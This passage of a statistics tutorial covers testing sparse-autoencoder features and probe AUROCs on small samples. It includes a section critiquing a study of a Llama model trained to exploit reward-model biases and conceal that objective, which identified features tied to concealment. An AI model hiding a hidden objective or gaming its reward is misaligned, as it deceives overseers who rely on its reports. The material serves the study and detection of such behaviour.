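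Carlson suggests checking the method with randomly assigned placebo labels, which make every discovery false. In another experiment with 879 responses, this check showed no excess of false positives until k passed 1,700, so the method can work far beyond the range the theory covers. With 40 documents in each dataset, shuffling the labels is safer than the bootstrap because it doesn't rely on a large sample.

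### What 80 documents rule out

A strict cutoff can be impossible to reach in a small sample. With 12 documents in each dataset, a feature that perfectly separates them has p = 2/2,704,156 ≈ 7.4 × 10⁻⁷, just below the Bonferroni cutoff. With 11 in each, the lowest possible p-value is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, so no feature can pass.

The table shows how often a feature must fire in the 40 outputs to pass Fisher's test if it never fires in the 40 references.

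| Correction | Cutoff | Outputs in which the feature must fire |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5% level | 0.05 | 6 |
| BH at 10%, 50 discoveries | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 |
| BY at 10%, 50 discoveries | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 18 |

The feature in the running example fires in 14 outputs and four references, but it would have to fire in 26 outputs to pass Bonferroni. If its true firing frequencies are 35% in outputs and 10% in references, Fisher's test has 72% power at the 5% level and less than 0.5% at the Bonferroni cutoff. Reaching 80% power would take about 190 documents on each side at the Bonferroni cutoff, or about 135 at the BH cutoff for 50 discoveries. Finding no significant features with 80 documents in total is therefore compatible with many real differences of this size.

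### Filtering before testing

Testing fewer features allows a higher cutoff. Whether this is safe depends on how the researcher chooses them.

Researchers can safely drop features that fire in few of the 80 documents if they count firings in the pooled data without looking at the dataset labels. Shuffling the labels does not change a feature's total, so under the null hypothesis the total is unrelated to which dataset the feature favours. Carlson, for example, drops features that never fire in the sample and so could not show a difference.

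The statistician Robert Tarone showed that the Bonferroni cutoff can be raised when the data are counts. A feature that fires in 17 of 80 documents has p ≥ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ however those firings are divided, so it can never be a false positive at the original cutoff and doesn't need to count as a test. Suppose 5,000 features fire in 16 to 64 documents. Dividing 0.05 by 5,000 gives a cutoff of 10⁻⁵. The other features' p-values cannot fall that low, because even a perfect split of 15 firings gives p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Only the 5,000 can produce false positives, and their probabilities of doing so still add up to at most 5%. The cutoff is now 13 times higher, and a feature that never fires in the references must fire in 16 outputs instead of 18 to be significant.

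The cutoff in Tarone's rule depends on how many features can reach it, so the researcher finds the smallest number K such that at most K features can reach a p-value of 0.05/K, and uses 0.05/K as the cutoff. The Westfall–Young method with Fisher p-values makes a similar adjustment automatically, because features that cannot reach a low p-value never have the lowest one.

When a researcher picks the features with the largest differences and tests them on the same documents, the correction for multiple comparisons has to count all the features they were picked from. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) keeps the 16 to 256 features with the largest difference in mean between two classes of text, then fits a classifier to rank them, which is a reasonable way to find candidates. But suppose a researcher kept 256 of 65,536 features this way and tested them on the same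 documents with a cutoff of 0.05/256 ≈ 0.0002. If no feature differed and the p-values were uniform, about 13 would still pass, because the researcher chose the 256 by looking at all 65,536 differences.

A filter can be statistically valid and still select poor features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ranking by raw firing frequency favoured features that are always on, and every "most interpretable" feature it returned had "the" as its top token. For document comparisons, an upper limit on firing frequency is as useful as a lower one, because a feature that fires in all 80 documents cannot differ in frequency between the two datasets.

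### Discovery and confirmation halves

A researcher can use the labels freely to choose features if those features are then tested on separate documents. The researcher uses one part of the data for discovery, which can include ranking features, reading examples and trying several methods. The researcher then writes down a short list of features and tests it once on the other part, correcting only for the number of features on the list. All documents from the same prompt have to go into the same part.

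With only 40 documents on each side, splitting the data greatly reduces statistical power. Suppose the researcher uses 20 outputs and 20 references for discovery and the rest to confirm ten features, with a cutoff of 0.05/10 = 0.005. A feature that never fires in the references must then fire in 8 of the 20 outputs, or 40%. Testing all features on all the documents required 45%, so the gain is small, and the feature must also be among the ten chosen in the discovery half. If the feature from the running example divides evenly, it fires in 7 outputs and 2 references in each half. This gives p ≈ 0.13, which would not be significant even if it were the only feature tested. The feature would also be hard to find in the discovery half. Among 5,000 unchanged features that each fire in 9 of the 40 discovery documents, about 300 would show at least as large an excess in the outputs.

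With thousands of documents, splitting costs much less. In HypotheSAEs, the method described by Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, the goal is to find properties of a text that predict an outcome. The steps are:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, which are lists of 1,536 numbers summarising each text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that leaves exactly 20 of them in use.
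3. Ask a language model to describe what each of the 20 features responds to.
4. Have another language model judge whether each description applies to each held-out text.
5. Test whether the 20 judgements predict the outcome, with a cutoff of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

Movva and colleagues applied this to three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article, and which one got more clicks; restaurant reviews and their star ratings; and speeches in the US Congress and the speaker's party. The held-out sets had 4,400, 10,000 and 12,000 items, respectively. In each dataset, 15 of the 20 hypotheses were significant, or 45 of 60 in total. Three other methods, a topic model and two that rely more heavily on language models, each produced between 20 and 24 significant hypotheses in total.

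The final test includes all 20 hypotheses in one regression, so a hypothesis passes only if it predicts something that the others do not. This prevents a method from scoring well by stating the same property in different words. But with so many texts, a significant hypothesis can still be weak. For the headlines, the 15 significant hypotheses had individual AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

The test in HypotheSAEs also applies to the description and not to the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two can differ. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, define the separation of a feature as the average outcome when it fires minus the average when it doesn't, ignoring the sign. The separations of the feature and its description differ by at most

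(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share without the feature)

Precision is how often the feature fires on texts that contain the concept, and recall is how often the concept appears in texts on which the feature fires. With "is a model output" as the outcome, the running feature's separation is 14/18 − 26/62 ≈ 0.36. If these were the true frequencies, and a description had a precision and recall of 0.8 and applied as often as the feature fires, its separation could be lower than the feature's by up to 0.2/0.775 ≈ 0.26, which would leave about 0.10. A fairly accurate description may therefore capture a much weaker difference than the feature itself.

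Interpretability researchers also split their data. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts to select features with the BH method within each task, and another 1,755 to measure the effect of changing those features.

### The 43 concealment features

The forum study that compared concealing with confessing responses ran a t-test on each of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit biases in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective. The study averaged the model's activations over each response in the 3,573 pairs and encoded the average with the SAE. It reported 43 features with p-values below the Bonferroni cutoff of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

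The study included several useful controls:

- On a different dataset, which contrasted exploiting the biases with not exploiting them, the concealment features showed no difference (p > 0.5).
- Passing the same responses through the original Llama, without the deceptive training, removed the difference for one feature and halved it for another. A third feature, which had not passed Bonferroni, differed even more in the original model. Since the text was the same, the first two results suggest that training changed how the model represents it, while the third may reflect wording that any model would register.
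- Two features that did not pass Bonferroni but showed the same difference in repeated runs appeared in a separate list.

A follow-up compared three stages of training. Two of the features showed almost no difference until the researchers trained the model to resist questioning. This helps explain where the difference comes from, but the follow-up used the same responses, so it doesn't independently confirm the list.

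The study's text describes paired t-tests, but its code runs independent ones, as the follow-up acknowledges. This error probably made the study miss features, because responses to the same prompt are likely to be similar and an independent test treats variation between prompts as noise. If the two responses had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would reduce a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁰.

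One of the five features listed as passing Bonferroni has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the stated cutoff. A paired test might well put it below the cutoff, but it doesn't belong on the list as published. The code also counts significant features in both directions, so some of the 43 may be more active during confession, although the text says that all of them are more active during concealment.

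The study also found too few small p-values. If all 65,536 features were unchanged and had uniform p-values, about 66 would fall below 0.001. Only 54 did, and just 11 of those were features that hadn't passed Bonferroni. Many features probably never fired. A t-test on a column of zeros gives no p-value, and the code counts this as not significant. A feature that fires in only ten of the 7,146 responses can't get below 0.001 either. Using independent tests on paired data also makes small p-values rarer. The study therefore probably ran far fewer than 65,536 meaningful tests, and dropping the silent features beforehand would have safely raised the cutoff.

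The choice of test may also explain the result of one control. The difference disappeared when the study averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone, and the study concluded that the signal is specific to the response. But the earlier part of the conversation is the same on both sides, so including it shrinks the gap between the averages and adds variation between prompts. An independent test treats that variation as noise, whereas a paired test would subtract it and might still have detected the signal.

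The 43 features are very unlikely to be mainly chance findings, since a cutoff of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ allows only 0.05 false positives on average if the p-values are valid. But they may reflect the style of the evasive responses rather than concealment itself. One responds to phrases like "As an AI language model", and another to opening with praise for the question. A study of evasive answers on harmless topics could test whether the features track style.

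### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of features that serve as controls. The researcher generates a copy of every feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but is generated without using the label. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. If feature j has weight β_j and its copy has weight β̃_j, its score is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

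If the feature adds no information about the label, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q

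*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. The SAE for the small model Pythia-70M had 32,768 features. The study kept the 512 with the highest average activation, which is a safe filter because it ignores the labels. At q = 10%, it selected 129 of these, with t = 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

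The FDR guarantee requires copies that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. The study generated them from a normal distribution with the same means and nearly the same correlations, which is a poor model of a feature that is zero most of the time. One of the ten top-ranked features fires in only 5.2% of inputs, but its copy takes a different non-zero value, often negative, in practically every sentence. A classifier may treat two such columns differently even if neither relates to sentiment, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. The abstract mentions the normal approximation, but the list of contributions says that the method does not assume normality.

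Even if the approximation is good, the results don't support the study's claim that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", because controlling the FDR limits only the average share of false positives over repetitions. The study also generated only one set of random copies, and another set could lead to a different list of discoveries.

It also calls the 75% of features left unselected noise or spurious correlations. An unselected feature may instead be too weak to detect with 4,096 sentences, or it may carry the same information as another feature. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two features both fire on praise, neither may add much to the other, and the method can miss both even though each is clearly more common in positive reviews. A researcher comparing two datasets would usually want to find both.

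The study cites a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.4 between selected and unselected features as evidence that the selected ones are real, but this is partly circular because the method selected features by their scores. The average unselected score was 0.067 in absolute value and every selected score was at least 0.158, so the ratio could not have been below about 2.4. The features with the most negative scores, which the study calls misleading, may just be uninformative. A feature without any information is as likely to score below zero as above it, so a few strongly negative scores can arise by chance among hundreds of features.

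Knockoffs are also poorly suited to 80 documents. The study needed more documents than features to estimate the correlations reliably, so the running example would be limited to fewer than 80 features. Because of the "1 +" in the formula, the method must also select at least ten features or none at q = 10%, and at least 20 or none at q = 5%.

### Stopping at any sample size

If a researcher tests after every new batch of documents and stops at the first p < 0.05, the false-positive rate rises above 5%, reaching about 14% with five equally spaced checks. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and a large value is evidence against the null.

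We can think of an e-value as the money held after a series of bets at fair odds, starting with one unit. Suppose each prompt has one output and one reference response. Whenever a feature fires in only one of the two, the researcher bets that it fired in the output. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.6 and a wrong one by 0.4. If the feature is equally likely to have fired in either, the average multiplier is 1, so the researcher cannot expect to gain. The probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the researcher checks.

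In the earlier paired example, the feature fired only in the output for 11 prompts and only in the reference for 1. The e-value is 1.6¹¹ × 0.4 ≈ 70, which corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/70, or 0.014. A one-sided McNemar's test gives 0.003 for the same data. The e-value provides weaker evidence because it has to remain valid no matter when testing stops.

The e-BH method sorts the e-values of all m features from highest to lowest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq), where q is the target FDR, and selects the top k features. It controls the FDR under any dependence, without the factor of 11.7 in BY. For 50 discoveries among 65,536 features at q = 10%, each e-value must be at least 13,107. Reaching this with the bets above would take 21 consecutive wins, so the method is better suited to studies that can keep collecting data than to a fixed set of 80 documents.

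Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applied e-BH to a different null hypothesis, that removing a feature from a model's activations does not affect the model's behaviour. The test compared paired runs with and without each feature. In an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs. In a second task, GPT-2 small had to supply the name that completes a sentence about one person giving something to another. The method rejected the null hypothesis for 6 of 89 candidate features at an FDR of 5%, and five of those six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

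Knockoffs with a normal approximation found none of the 89 on the same data. Khera's comparison may be weak evidence about the quality of the approximation, because at a 5% target the usual knockoff rule selects either at least 20 features or none. If only six or so matter, it will normally select none. The two methods also test different things, since a feature can matter to the model's output without adding information about a label beyond what the other features supply.

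## How much an AUROC from tens of examples can tell

Single features are often poor detectors, so researchers combine many of them into a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that turns a model's activations or SAE features into one score per document. Suppose a trained probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on 40 new model outputs and 40 new reference documents. If the same probe were tested on another 80 documents, 40 of each kind, the second AUROC would differ from the first by more than 0.1 about one time in six. This variation occurs even with a fixed probe and new documents, and training and selection can introduce other errors.

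### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

The AUROC averages over 1,600 pairs of an output and a reference. It is much less precise than an average of 1,600 independent comparisons, because each document appears in 40 of the pairs. A single output with a very low score can lose all 40 of its comparisons. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error in 1982. For n positives, m negatives and an AUROC of A, it is

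SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both depend only on A:

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

For A = 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 10 documents per class, SE² is (0.16 + 9 × 0.0267 + 9 × 0.0711)/100 = 0.0104, so the standard error is 0.102. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 0.60 to 1.00.

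This interval is symmetric, although an AUROC of 0.80 has more room to fall than to rise. If the AUROC were slightly higher, the upper end would exceed 1. To avoid this, *Continuous diagnostic tests*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends calculating the interval for log(A/(1 − A)) and converting its ends back to AUROCs. On the log scale, the standard error is SE/(A(1 − A)).

| Documents per class | Standard error at 0.80 | Plain 95% interval | Log-odds 95% interval |
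|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.102 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.53–0.93 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.66–0.94 | 0.63–0.91 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.68–0.88 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.73–0.85 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many documents in each class. With 10 positives, increasing the negatives from 10 to 1,000 reduces the standard error by only a sixth, to 0.085.

A researcher who wants to be confident that an AUROC is above a given value needs far more than tens of documents. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) calculates that a score with a true AUROC of 0.90 needs 412 examples, half in each class, for an 80% chance that the lower end of the confidence interval is above 0.85.

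### The band around chance

To test whether a probe is better than guessing, the researcher needs the variance of the AUROC for a useless probe, which is

(n + m + 1)/(12nm)

Under the null hypothesis, the variance of the AUROC is the Mann–Whitney variance from earlier divided by (nm)². With 10 documents per class, the standard deviation is 0.132, so an AUROC has to reach about 0.76 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The cutoff is 0.68 with 20 per class and 0.63 with 40. The exact test requires 0.77 with 10 per class.

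A probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 would pass this test about 30% of the time with 10 documents per class, 60% with 20 and 90% with 40. With 10 per class, every significant AUROC is at least 0.77, so all of this probe's significant results would be overestimates. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see only these overestimates.

Published detectors are sometimes tested on samples this small. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, study detectors for malicious instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads. Two of their test suites have 25 and 26 samples, before the split into training and evaluation data. Another dataset has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless samples. Even if all of these were used for evaluation, the cutoff would be 0.64, compared with 0.70 for 16 samples of each kind. Adding more attacks would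 barely lower the cutoff, because the 16 harmless samples limit the precision.

### Which interval to use

DeLong's method estimates the standard error of the AUROC without assuming a distribution for the scores. The researcher computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by n, the number of positives, plus the variance of the second set divided by m, the number of negatives.

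This matters when there are many ties. The running feature has an AUROC of 0.625 if we record only whether it fires. The 14 outputs in which it fires each have a share of 0.95, and the other 26 each have a share of 0.45. DeLong's standard error is 0.045, which gives an interval of 0.54–0.71 if the researcher chose the feature in advance. The Hanley–McNeil formula ignores the ties and gives a standard error of 0.062, for an interval of 0.50–0.75. DeLong's method is therefore preferable for single SAE features. For a probe with continuous scores, the two methods usually give similar standard errors.

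The bootstrap is the most common alternative. It draws documents from the sample with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a percentile interval.

The coverage of a confidence interval is how often it contains the true AUROC. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) measured coverage in simulations of credit scores, where the positives are borrowers who default. The simulations combined 5 to 50 defaulters with 250 other borrowers and set the true AUROC at about 0.716. With 15 or fewer defaulters, both the normal and the bootstrap intervals had coverage below 95%, and the bootstrap did worse. Coverage was satisfactory with more defaulters. But with 20 or fewer, the intervals often included 0.5, so they could not rule out that the score was no better than chance.

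Tasche ran only 100 simulations per setting, so a coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. He also used the "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the resampled values around the estimate, so percentile intervals may behave somewhat differently. Part of the problem affects any bootstrap, though, because five positives can produce only 126 different resamples, however many are drawn.

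The log-odds interval seems to do better. In *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, DeLong's standard error on the log-odds scale gave accurate intervals with as few as 63 examples in total. This interval is a sensible default for 40 documents per class, unless the AUROC is 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show why normal approximations fail in small evaluations of language models. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent values are approximately normal. They studied accuracy, which is simpler than AUROC. They drew 100 true accuracies between 0 and 1, simulated 200 sets of answers for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and computed several kinds of interval. The normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often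 with fewer.

The standard error comes from the same small sample as the accuracy, so if a model happens to answer nearly every question correctly, its estimated accuracy is too high and its estimated standard error is too low. If it answers all of them correctly, the standard error is zero. The bootstrap has the same defect because it only resamples the observed answers. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) reports that the bootstrap interval's worst-case coverage for a proportion is zero at any sample size. For example, if a model errs once in a million questions, almost every sample of 40 will contain no errors, and the bootstrap interval for the error rate will run from 0 to 0.

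Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single accuracy: the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that a test would not reject, where the test calculates the standard error from the accuracy being tested. The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the normal interval.

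The Wilson interval helps most in small samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared Wilson intervals for accuracy with three kinds of bootstrap interval. Wilson had better coverage at all nine sample sizes, but the difference was small with 50 or more examples.

The Wilson method can be adapted to an AUROC, which is not a proportion of independent trials, by using the Hanley–McNeil formula for the standard error. The interval contains every candidate true AUROC that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated at the candidate value. For an observed AUROC of 0.80 with 10 documents per class, this score-type interval is 0.54–0.93, almost the same as the log-odds interval. Unlike the log-odds interval, it also works for a perfect score.

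Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, adapt the normal interval for a single proportion into an AUROC interval simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator. They do this because existing methods are relatively complicated and many perform poorly in small samples or at high AUROCs.

### Perfect scores and missing positives

Suppose a probe ranks all 10 outputs above all 10 references. The outputs also all rank above the references in every bootstrap resample, so the AUROC is always 1 and the bootstrap interval is 1.00–1.00. DeLong's method gives the same interval because it estimates variance from the share of the other group that each document is ranked correctly against, and every share is 1.

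A sample AUROC of 1.00 from so few documents does not justify an interval of 1.00–1.00. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 will reach 1.00 on 10 documents per class about 5% of the time. When the sample AUROC is 1.00, the score-type interval is 0.80–1.00 with 10 documents per class, 0.90–1.00 with 20 and 0.95–1.00 with 40. These intervals are somewhat too wide, but much more accurate than 1.00–1.00.

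The bootstrap can also fail to return an interval. AUROC is undefined without at least one positive and one negative, and a resample drawn from all the documents together may contain only one class. If 3 of 40 documents are positive, the probability that a resample has no positives, and therefore no AUROC, is (37/40)⁴⁰, or 4.4%.

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) tests whether a language model's activations, recorded just before it starts to answer, predict whether the answer will be correct. Vera took 200 questions for each combination of model and benchmark and held out a fifth (40) for testing. Correct answers are the positives. On AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, Mistral-7B answered only 13 of the 200 correctly when asked for a direct answer, so a random 40 would contain two or three positives. The held-out AUROC was 0.74, but the paper's table has no confidence interval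 for it because some resamples contained only one class.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model gave 22 correct answers, and the probe's held-out AUROC was 0.57 with an interval of 0.37–0.79. That interval runs from worse than chance to quite useful, so the 0.57 is not evidence that the activations carry no information about correctness.

Even this interval may be too narrow. A random fifth of the questions would contain four or five correct answers, and with five, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of 0.29–0.85. But the held-out questions may have contained more correct answers than expected.

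The table has 18 held-out AUROCs, and six of the 17 available intervals exclude 0.5. Vera's main results table has intervals about half as wide. For example, when Qwen-2.5-7B reasoned step by step on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the AUROC was 0.69 (interval 0.61–0.76) in the main table and 0.71 (0.56–0.84) in the held-out table. The narrower interval is about what the Hanley–McNeil formula gives for all 200 questions rather than 40. The main table marks three AUROCs as better than chance, but only the one for ARC-Challenge has a held-out interval that excludes 0.5. The other two fall from 0.65 to 0.60 and from 0.61 to 0.46 on the held-out questions.

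One way to avoid resamples with an undefined AUROC is to draw positives and negatives separately, keeping the original number of each. The interval can then always be computed, but three positives have only 10 different resamples. With so few positives, reporting each one's score is more informative.

### Resampling by document, prompt or trajectory

All of these intervals assume independent documents. If several documents share a prompt, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts and keep each prompt's documents together. The same applies when each prompt has one output and one reference. Keeping these pairs together usually narrows the interval, because a prompt that raises both scores has little effect on their order.

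Correlation within prompts widens the interval in the example with five outputs from each of eight prompts and five references from each of eight others. If the AUROC is 0.80 and the DeLong shares have a correlation of 0.3 within prompts, the design effect is again 2.2, so the standard error rises from 0.050 to 0.050 × √2.2 = 0.074. This is slightly more than the standard error for 20 independent documents per class.

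The same applies to an AI agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps it takes in one task. If a probe scores 50 steps in each of 20 trajectories, there are 1,000 scores but only 20 independent units. The bootstrap should resample whole trajectories, even if some steps in a trajectory are positive and others negative.

Treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent can make a confidence interval unreliable. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of virus tests in pigs, simulated repeated measurements on the same animals. When animals differed strongly, 95% intervals from an ordinary bootstrap that resampled individual measurements contained the true value only 63% to 82% of the time in the affected settings.

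Drawing whole groups is not always enough. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a text classifier that is right 90% of the time on average but does better on some people's texts than on others'. She compared the cluster bootstrap, which draws people and keeps all their texts, with the hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people and then draws again from each person's texts.

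With about 30 texts per person and fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's intervals had coverage below 90%. Anglin improved both methods by adding an artificial person with one correct and one incorrect classification, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when nearly every classification is correct. With this addition, coverage at 20 people was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With only three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were slightly too wide, while the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%.

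These results are for proportions such as accuracy and recall, so they may not transfer exactly to AUROC, but having few groups is a problem for any such interval. Anglin's formula-based intervals account for this by replacing 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus the number of strata. The example with eight prompts on each side has 14 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 2.14 and the interval around 0.80 widens to 0.64–0.96.

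Bowyer and colleagues found that, for clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes, unlike the usual clustered standard errors.

### Comparing two probes

When two probes score the same documents, their errors are related. An output that is hard to recognise will probably get a low score from both. The variance of the difference between their AUROCs is

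SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.70 with 40 documents per class, so the standard errors are 0.050 and 0.058. If the probes were scored on separate documents, r would be zero and the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.077 (p ≈ 0.19). If they share documents and r is 0.7, the standard error is 0.043 and p ≈ 0.02.

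The separate intervals for the two probes, 0.70–0.90 and 0.59–0.81, overlap in both cases, yet the interval for their difference in the paired case is 0.02–0.18, which excludes zero. Overlapping intervals therefore do not show that two probes are equally good, and the researcher should calculate an interval for the difference.

DeLong's method estimates the correlation from the shares, because each document has one share for each probe. With a bootstrap, the researcher accounts for the correlation by drawing one set of documents, calculating both AUROCs on it and recording the difference. Drawing a separate set for each probe would lose the benefit of pairing.

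Small samples remain a problem even with pairing. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models answering the same few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference in accuracy had coverage well below their nominal level. With more than two candidates, the intervals also have to account for the number of comparisons. Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015), in *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, construct joint intervals for several AUROCs, using the correlation between them to avoid correcting more strictly than necessary.

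### From AUROC to false alarms

The AUROC summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 85% of positives when it flags 10% of negatives. It catches 50% when it flags 1% of negatives, and 22% when it flags 0.1%. If the score distributions have other shapes, these percentages could be very different at the same AUROC.

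Tens of negatives are too few to estimate false-alarm rates this low with much precision. Suppose the researcher fixes a threshold in advance and none of 10 references exceeds it. If the true false-alarm rate is r, this happens with probability (1 − r)¹⁰. The probability falls to 5% at r = 26%, so 26% is the 95% upper bound on r. With no false alarms among 40 references, the bound is 7%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 references without a false alarm.

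How precisely recall (the hit rate) can be estimated depends on the number of positives. In Anglin's example, with 30 positives and a recall of 88%, the normal-approximation interval is 76% to nearly 100%, and the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%. She calculates that a probe with a true recall of 90% needs 145 positives for a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points on either side.

These calculations assume a fixed threshold, but researchers often choose it from the negatives, for instance so that 4 of the 40 references exceed it. The false-alarm rate is then 10% in the sample, but the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 24%. If 28 of 40 outputs exceed the threshold, the Wilson interval for the hit rate is 55% to 82%. That interval is too narrow for the hit rate at a true false-alarm rate of 10%, because the threshold that gives that rate is also uncertain.

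*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) found in simulations that coverage was generally too low for Wilson intervals that ignored the uncertainty in the threshold. A bootstrap that resampled both classes did well except at low false-alarm rates, where the estimated hit rates were noticeably biased. Monitoring systems usually have to operate at these low rates.

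Most documents in real use are negatives, so even a probe with a high AUROC can flag mostly false positives. Suppose a company runs a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on 100,000 documents, of which 100 are positive. If the probe catches 50 of the positives at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 negatives, and fewer than 5% of the flagged documents are positive. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common positives are.

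If the company knows only that the probe raised no false alarms on 40 references, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, the probe would flag about 7,200 negatives. Even if it also caught all 100 positives, fewer than 1 in 70 of the flagged documents would be positive.

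## Probes trained and selected on small samples

The intervals in the previous section assume that the probe is already finished and is tested on new documents. A researcher with 40 model outputs and 40 references usually has to use the same documents to train the probe, choose its settings and estimate its AUROC. If this is done carelessly, a probe that does no better than chance can have an estimated AUROC close to 1.

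### Why a perfect training score means nothing

A linear probe gives each document the score w · x + b, where x is the document's activation vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the probe has 4,097 parameters. To give every output a score of 1 and every reference a score of 0, these parameters have to satisfy 80 equations, one per document. A solution exists for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, unless one document's vector is an exact weighted average of the others (negative weights allowed). The training AUROC can therefore reach 1.00 whether or not the datasets differ.

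Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how this depends on the number of inputs. Take N documents in general position, which means roughly that there are no exact coincidences among their vectors. A linear probe with d inputs and a constant can perfectly separate this many of the 2ᴺ possible labellings:

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

A linear probe with 79 inputs can separate 80 documents under every possible labelling, and one with 39 inputs can do so for half of the labellings. With ten inputs fixed in advance, only about 3 labellings in a trillion are separable, so a perfect training score would be strong evidence of a difference between the datasets. But there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick ten features from 65,536, so a perfect score is no longer strong evidence if the researcher searched for a set that works well.

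Penalizing large weights does not prevent overfitting. A very strong penalty turns the probe into a simple difference of means, which scores each document by its position along the direction from the average reference to the average output. Each training document contributes to its own dataset's average, which shifts its score towards the correct class. If activations vary independently along 100 directions and the two datasets do not differ, this probe has a training AUROC of about 0.94 with 40 documents per class.

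### How choosing the best result inflates it

Held-out documents give an unbiased score if the researcher uses them only once. But researchers often use them to choose the layer, token position or penalty strength, and then report the best score, which is biased upward. The table shows the average best AUROC when every candidate's true AUROC is 0.5, calculated with a normal approximation and treating the candidates' scores as independent.

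| Useless candidates | 20 held-out documents per class | 40 held-out documents per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 65,536 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

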